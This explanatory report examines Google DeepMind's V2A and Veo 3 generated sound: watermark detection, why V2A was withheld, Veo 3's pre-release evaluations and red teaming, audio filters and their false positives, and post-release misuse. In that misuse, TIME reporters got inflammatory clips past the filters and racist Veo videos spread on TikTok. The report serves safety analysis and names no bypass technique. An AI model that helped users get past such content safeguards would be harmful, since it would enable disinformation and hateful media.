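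Google's guidance on negative results is inconsistent. The Detector's FAQ says that the absence of a detected mark doesn't entirely rule out AI, and advises people to collect other evidence before making a decision. Google's help page for Gemini says that if no mark is detected, Google AI did not create or edit the image or video. That claim is too strong, because the same page says that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations and that very simple content may not have enough detail to hold one.

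A positive result shows that one of the participating companies' tools probably made or edited some part of the file, but not that the clip is deceptive. For example, a documentary with real footage and a Lyria soundtrack would test positive.

All of this assumes that somebody checks. If people had checked one in ten of the 1,000 fake clips, chosen at random, they would have caught about 27. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, while people had used Gemini's verification 50 million times. That is roughly one check for every 2,000 marked images and videos, and many of the files checked presumably had no mark. Use has since risen to a million checks a day, according to Rijo. The Detector's terms forbid bulk checking by software, so a website can't use it to screen everything its users upload.

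When millions of people watch a clip, it matters less if few of them check for a watermark, because one journalist can check and publish the result. In *Google DeepMind's new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI's Sora* (Fortune, 2024), Meyer wrote that SynthID could make political disinformation harder if people check for it, but that victims of more mundane fraud are less likely to look. Someone who receives a voice message from a supposed relative asking for money may be the only person who ever hears it, and has no reason to check it unless they already suspect a fake.

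## Why V2A was withheld and what was tested before Veo 3

A watermark helps only once generated sound is in circulation, but Google DeepMind also committed to putting V2A through "rigorous safety assessments and testing" before it considered opening the system to the wider public. The company didn't name the tests, set a standard for passing them, give a date or promise that a release would follow. In *Google's Next Magic Trick is Making AI Sound For Your Generative Videos*, Chen noted at the time that the company had not described the extent of the tests.

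### Danger, quality or product plans

A company may withhold an AI system because it judges the system too dangerous to release, which is the reason people often have in mind. It may also do so because the system doesn't work well enough or because it wants the technology for a later product. Google DeepMind never said which of these reasons applied to V2A, and more than one may have.

DeepMind's own statements only partly support the claim in TechRadar's *AI-generated movies will be here sooner than you think* that V2A remained a research project because the company was very aware of the potential for misuse and deepfakes. DeepMind mentioned misuse once, to explain the watermark, and didn't mention deepfakes. It also promised safety testing, but such testing wasn't unique to V2A. Google later used much the same types of evaluation for Veo 2, which generated silent video.

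The evidence that V2A wasn't good enough is more direct. Google DeepMind described its poor lip synchronization and said it was still working on the problem. Chen wrote that the mismatch between voice and mouth in the turkey clip "shatters the illusion", but found the footsteps and drum strokes convincing. Google DeepMind could have released V2A for sound effects and music without speech, so poor lip synchronization can't fully explain why it was withheld.

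The evidence that Google withheld V2A because of product plans comes from later events. Veo 3 arrived 11 months after the V2A announcement, and Erhan recalled that once users had heard Veo 3's sound, they could not see why a video model would lack it. If Google had expected this reaction, it would have had a commercial reason to save sound for its main video generator. Google has not said that it expected this, or that it had already planned Veo 3 when it announced V2A.

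Alternatively, Google DeepMind may never have decided to withhold V2A. Laboratories often show research without turning it into a product, and the company presented V2A as work in progress. Of the three explanations, quality has the best support, because the company itself described the defects.

Google was much clearer about a later restriction on speech editing in Gemini Omni Flash. In the May 2026 model card, Google DeepMind wrote that the model can change people's speech when it edits a video, and that the company was restricting this "for now" while it studied how to offer it safely. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) accordingly reported that Google was withholding speech editing. The company confirmed that the capability existed, that it was holding it back, and that safety was a reason, none of which it confirmed for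 V2A.

### The argument for waiting

Whatever Google DeepMind's reasons were, one argument for testing a system like V2A before public release is that matching speech makes fake video more convincing, testing can find and reduce harms, and a delay has few drawbacks. Each of these premises can be disputed.

Speech matters because a fake video can use it to state a false claim. The fake news report about a pothole that Annie Lab traced to Veo 3 would have been far less persuasive with a silent reporter. However, a forger in 2024 could already record a voice and lay it over a clip, and V2A's speech often didn't match the lip movements in the video. Google DeepMind also described no way to give V2A a sample of a particular person's voice to imitate.

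The sounds that V2A handled well could also be misused. Someone could take real footage of police facing a crowd and add gunshots timed to the officers' movements. Lip synchronization would not matter, and an investigator who checked the picture would find it was real. An editor can do this by hand, but with V2A it would have taken less time and skill.

Google reported that it found policy violations in Veo 3 and fixed specific issues before launch. But testers can miss problems they aren't looking for. In *SOTA Generative Media Panel*, Erhan, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a user who noticed that a Google model kept putting wedding rings on people's hands, which its developers had missed. They also explain that people can request too many kinds of video edit for any set of tests to cover, and that early access programs expose some of the remaining failures.

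This is a reason to let a small outside group use a system before everyone can. Google DeepMind said it was gathering feedback on V2A from creators and filmmakers, but did not say whether they could use it themselves.

The case for delaying a release depends partly on what rivals offer. ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, released a text-to-sound-effects generator at the end of May 2024. In June it published a demo app that took still frames from a video, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a prompt from them, and generated a matching effect. If a forger can get the same result elsewhere, one company's caution prevents little harm and deprives its users of a useful tool.

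A simple inequality shows how these considerations combine. Let h be the harm that an untested V2A would enable, s the share of it that people would cause anyway with other tools, r the fraction of the remainder that testing would prevent, and c the cost of the delay. Testing first is worthwhile if:

r(1 − s)h > c

Suppose h is 100, r is 0.4 and c is 10, with h and c in the same units. If other tools could cause a fifth of the harm anyway, testing prevents 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 32, which easily justifies the wait. If they could cause nine-tenths of it, testing prevents only 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 4, which is too little to justify waiting. Because the factors multiply, the argument for waiting fails if testing doesn't reduce harm or if other tools could cause all of it anyway, however large h is.

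The ElevenLabs app was a poor substitute for V2A. It worked from a few still frames, which can show a drum but not exactly when the stick hits it, and it didn't produce dialogue. The argument for waiting was therefore stronger for speech and closely timed sound than for ordinary background noise.

OpenAI had faced a similar choice that spring with Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. In March 2024 it announced that a small group of partners had been testing the model privately since late 2023. It said it was being cautious about a wider release because people could misuse synthetic voices. A year later it had still not released the cloning tool generally, although the same technology supplied preset voices for ChatGPT. Meanwhile, ElevenLabs and others sold voice cloning to the public, so OpenAI's restraint limited only the use of its own model.

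### What Google tested before Veo 3

Google has published no test results for V2A, so its evaluations of Veo 3 are the closest available evidence of how it examines generated sound. In its technical report, Google announces four forms of evaluation but lists only three: development evaluations, assurance evaluations and red teaming. The model card also lists a review by Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council.

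The developers tracked problems through development evaluations, in which they ran prompts designed to elicit violence, hate and sexual content. An automated classifier checked the results for policy violations. It considered text and video together because each can be harmless alone but harmful in combination. Google's example is the phrase "image of a pig" paired with a video of a person from a marginalized group. A generated voice speaking the phrase could create the same problem, but Google doesn't specify whether the classifier also processed the soundtrack.

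A separate team ran the assurance evaluations, using prompts that it kept from the developers. The tests included child sexual abuse, harassment, misinformation and deepfakes. The team used large sets of adversarial prompts for videos made from text and for those made from a supplied image. Because the range of possible harms was less well understood, it also did red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output.

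Google gives no violation rates. Google DeepMind's *Veo 2 Model Card* reported low violation rates in every area of content safety when filters were on. For Veo 3, the company wrote instead that it had found violations and mitigated specific issues. Without figures, nobody outside Google can tell whether Veo 3 performed worse than Veo 2.

Google gives numbers only for the bias test. Testers generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions, or 2,240 in total, and classified the people in them by perceived skin tone, age and gender. Veo 3 tended to generate people with lighter skin when the prompt didn't specify race.

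Sixteen videos per profession are enough to reveal a general tendency across professions, but too few to judge any single one. If women appeared in half of all Veo 3's videos of surgeons, the share in a random sample of 16 would typically be off by about 12 percentage points. For a share measured across all 2,240 videos, the typical error would be about one point. Google reports no comparable test of voices, such as whether Veo 3 gives certain accents to certain professions.

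Google also looked for more unusual dangers. Testers tried to use Veo 3 to make basic cybersecurity tutorials, viral videos that could raise money, and training data for harmful robots. They checked its depictions of explosives, radioactive materials and missiles, and concluded the model was too inaccurate to give meaningful help to someone planning an attack.

Some of this reassurance depended on defects in Veo 3 that later models may not share. It rendered text poorly, made small errors that revealed that its videos were generated, and favored dramatic camera angles that made it difficult to produce a realistic coercive video. By mid-2026, Erhan was calling Omni's text rendering "quite next level", though the Omni card still listed perfectly accurate text as a challenge.

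Deepfakes were the one capability the testers singled out. When they supplied an image, Veo 3 could produce "quite good" deepfakes, though these were worse than those from dedicated tools and much less controllable, particularly in speech. This comparison eases concern about skilled forgers, who can use the better tools, but less so about people who already have the Gemini app and would never install a specialized program.

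The Council, Google DeepMind's own governance body, reviewed the results and decided on release. The "independent review" in the card therefore means independence from the development team, not from the company. Google describes the red teamers inconsistently, as internal specialists and recruited participants in the technical report, but as internal and external teams in the card. Google doesn't say how many there were or how long they worked.

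Google dated the card May 23, 2025, three days after Veo 3's launch, so the first subscribers were already using the model when the summary appeared. According to the card, the evaluations took place before release, and nothing published contradicts that.

### Few results for sound

The remark about controlling speech in deepfakes is the only safety finding in the Veo 3 documents that specifically concerns sound. Google doesn't report how often Veo 3 produced hateful speech, cloned a recognizable voice or showed a real person saying something they never said. The assurance team may have tested for these things, since Google says it standardizes such evaluations by type of media, but it hasn't published any results.

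The documents for later models add little. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, listed no separate card for Veo 3.1 in November 2026. The company's card for a cheaper version, *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), reports no decline in safety compared with Veo 3.1, but readers can't see Veo 3.1's own results. For its methods, the card refers readers to the Veo 3 card.

The May 2026 card for Omni Flash describes a broader process, including automated red teaming at scale, but gives no safety results for picture or sound. Google DeepMind updated the Veo 3 card in January 2026 and the Omni Flash card in August, so these observations apply to the original versions. In November 2026, the safety section of *Creating your prompts*, Google DeepMind's product page for Omni, still listed only the types of evaluation.

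### Muted speech and audio filters

Google's product restrictions indicate more clearly which sounds worried it. On June 3, 2025, two weeks after Veo 3's launch, Google told users in its *Flow Help Centre* that speech was muted for minors and for "Frame to Video", which animates a supplied image. Frame to Video clips could still have environmental sound, so a user could animate a photograph of a street and hear traffic, but a person in the photograph couldn't talk.

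That restriction fits the finding about deepfakes. A photograph of a real person is the easiest starting point for a deepfake, and invented speech would make it more damaging. Google didn't give this reason, but called audio experimental and added "we're working on it" to the notice, so technical problems may also have played a part. When Fortin and colleagues opened Veo 3 to developers that July, they wrote that sound for image-to-video would come soon.

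Other filters apply before or after generation. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines* describes checks on prompts, including uploaded images and videos, for categories such as violent, sexual and derogatory content. Veo can also finish a request but return no video because of a problem with the audio. The error message lists the cause as "safety filters or other processing issues", so the user can't tell from it whether the request broke a rule.

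A developer describes repeated audio errors in a forum post, *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*. The prompt was for an animated scene set in the 1940s in which a man steps through a gate and reacts to the street. The developer simplified the description of the crowd, then removed the crowd, and got the same error each time. A similar scene with people visible through a window worked on the first attempt.

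Google didn't charge for the three failures, but they used up three of the developer's ten daily requests. The developer planned to replace the soundtrack anyway, but couldn't turn audio off in that version of the service or use a negative prompt alongside reference images.

This is one person's account, and the error message doesn't confirm that a safety filter was responsible. The account does show a drawback of generating sound and video together, since a problem with audio the user didn't want can block a usable video. Google has published no false-positive rate for its audio filters, so there is no way to tell how common the problem is.

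### Misuse after release

Reporters at *TIME* tested Veo 3's safeguards soon after launch with prompts for inflammatory scenes. In June 2025 they reported getting realistic clips of a crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple and of an election worker shredding ballots. Google told the magazine that it was committed to responsible development and was adding a visible watermark to Veo 3 videos. According to Google's help page for Flow that month, the visible watermark applied to Pro subscribers but not to those on the more expensive Ultra plan.

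The *TIME* test shows what a determined user could get past the filters, but not how often people did so. In July 2025, Media Matters, an American media watchdog, reported finding racist videos on TikTok, some with millions of views, that had Veo watermarks or otherwise appeared to come from Veo 3. These examples show that misuse happened and reached a large audience, though they can't show what share of Veo's output was harmful.

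Neither investigation isolates the effect of sound. The burning temple would be inflammatory without it, but a racist joke may depend entirely on what a character says. Both show that harmful requests could still get through after Google's pre-release testing. The testing and the fixes that followed may still have reduced the number of such clips, but nobody knows how many more Veo 3 would have produced without those fixes.

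### Did Google keep its commitment?

Taken literally, Google committed only to testing V2A before considering public access to it. Google has not announced such access, so there is no evidence that it broke this commitment, but there is also no evidence that it carried out the tests. It may have tested V2A privately, or moved on to Veo 3 before any testing was due.

Google's commitment to test can also be read more broadly, as covering the products that did bring generated sound to the public. Google says that Veo 3 went through several kinds of testing before release, that a separate team ran some of it, and that the testing led to changes. By that account, Google kept its commitment to test, but it remains unproven that the tests were rigorous for sound.

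Google could settle much of this by publishing a comparison of Veo's clips with and without sound. Testers would generate clips from a fixed set of harmful prompts, then have one group of raters judge them with sound and another judge them muted. The difference in violation rates would measure the added risk from sound, which V2A introduced in 2024.
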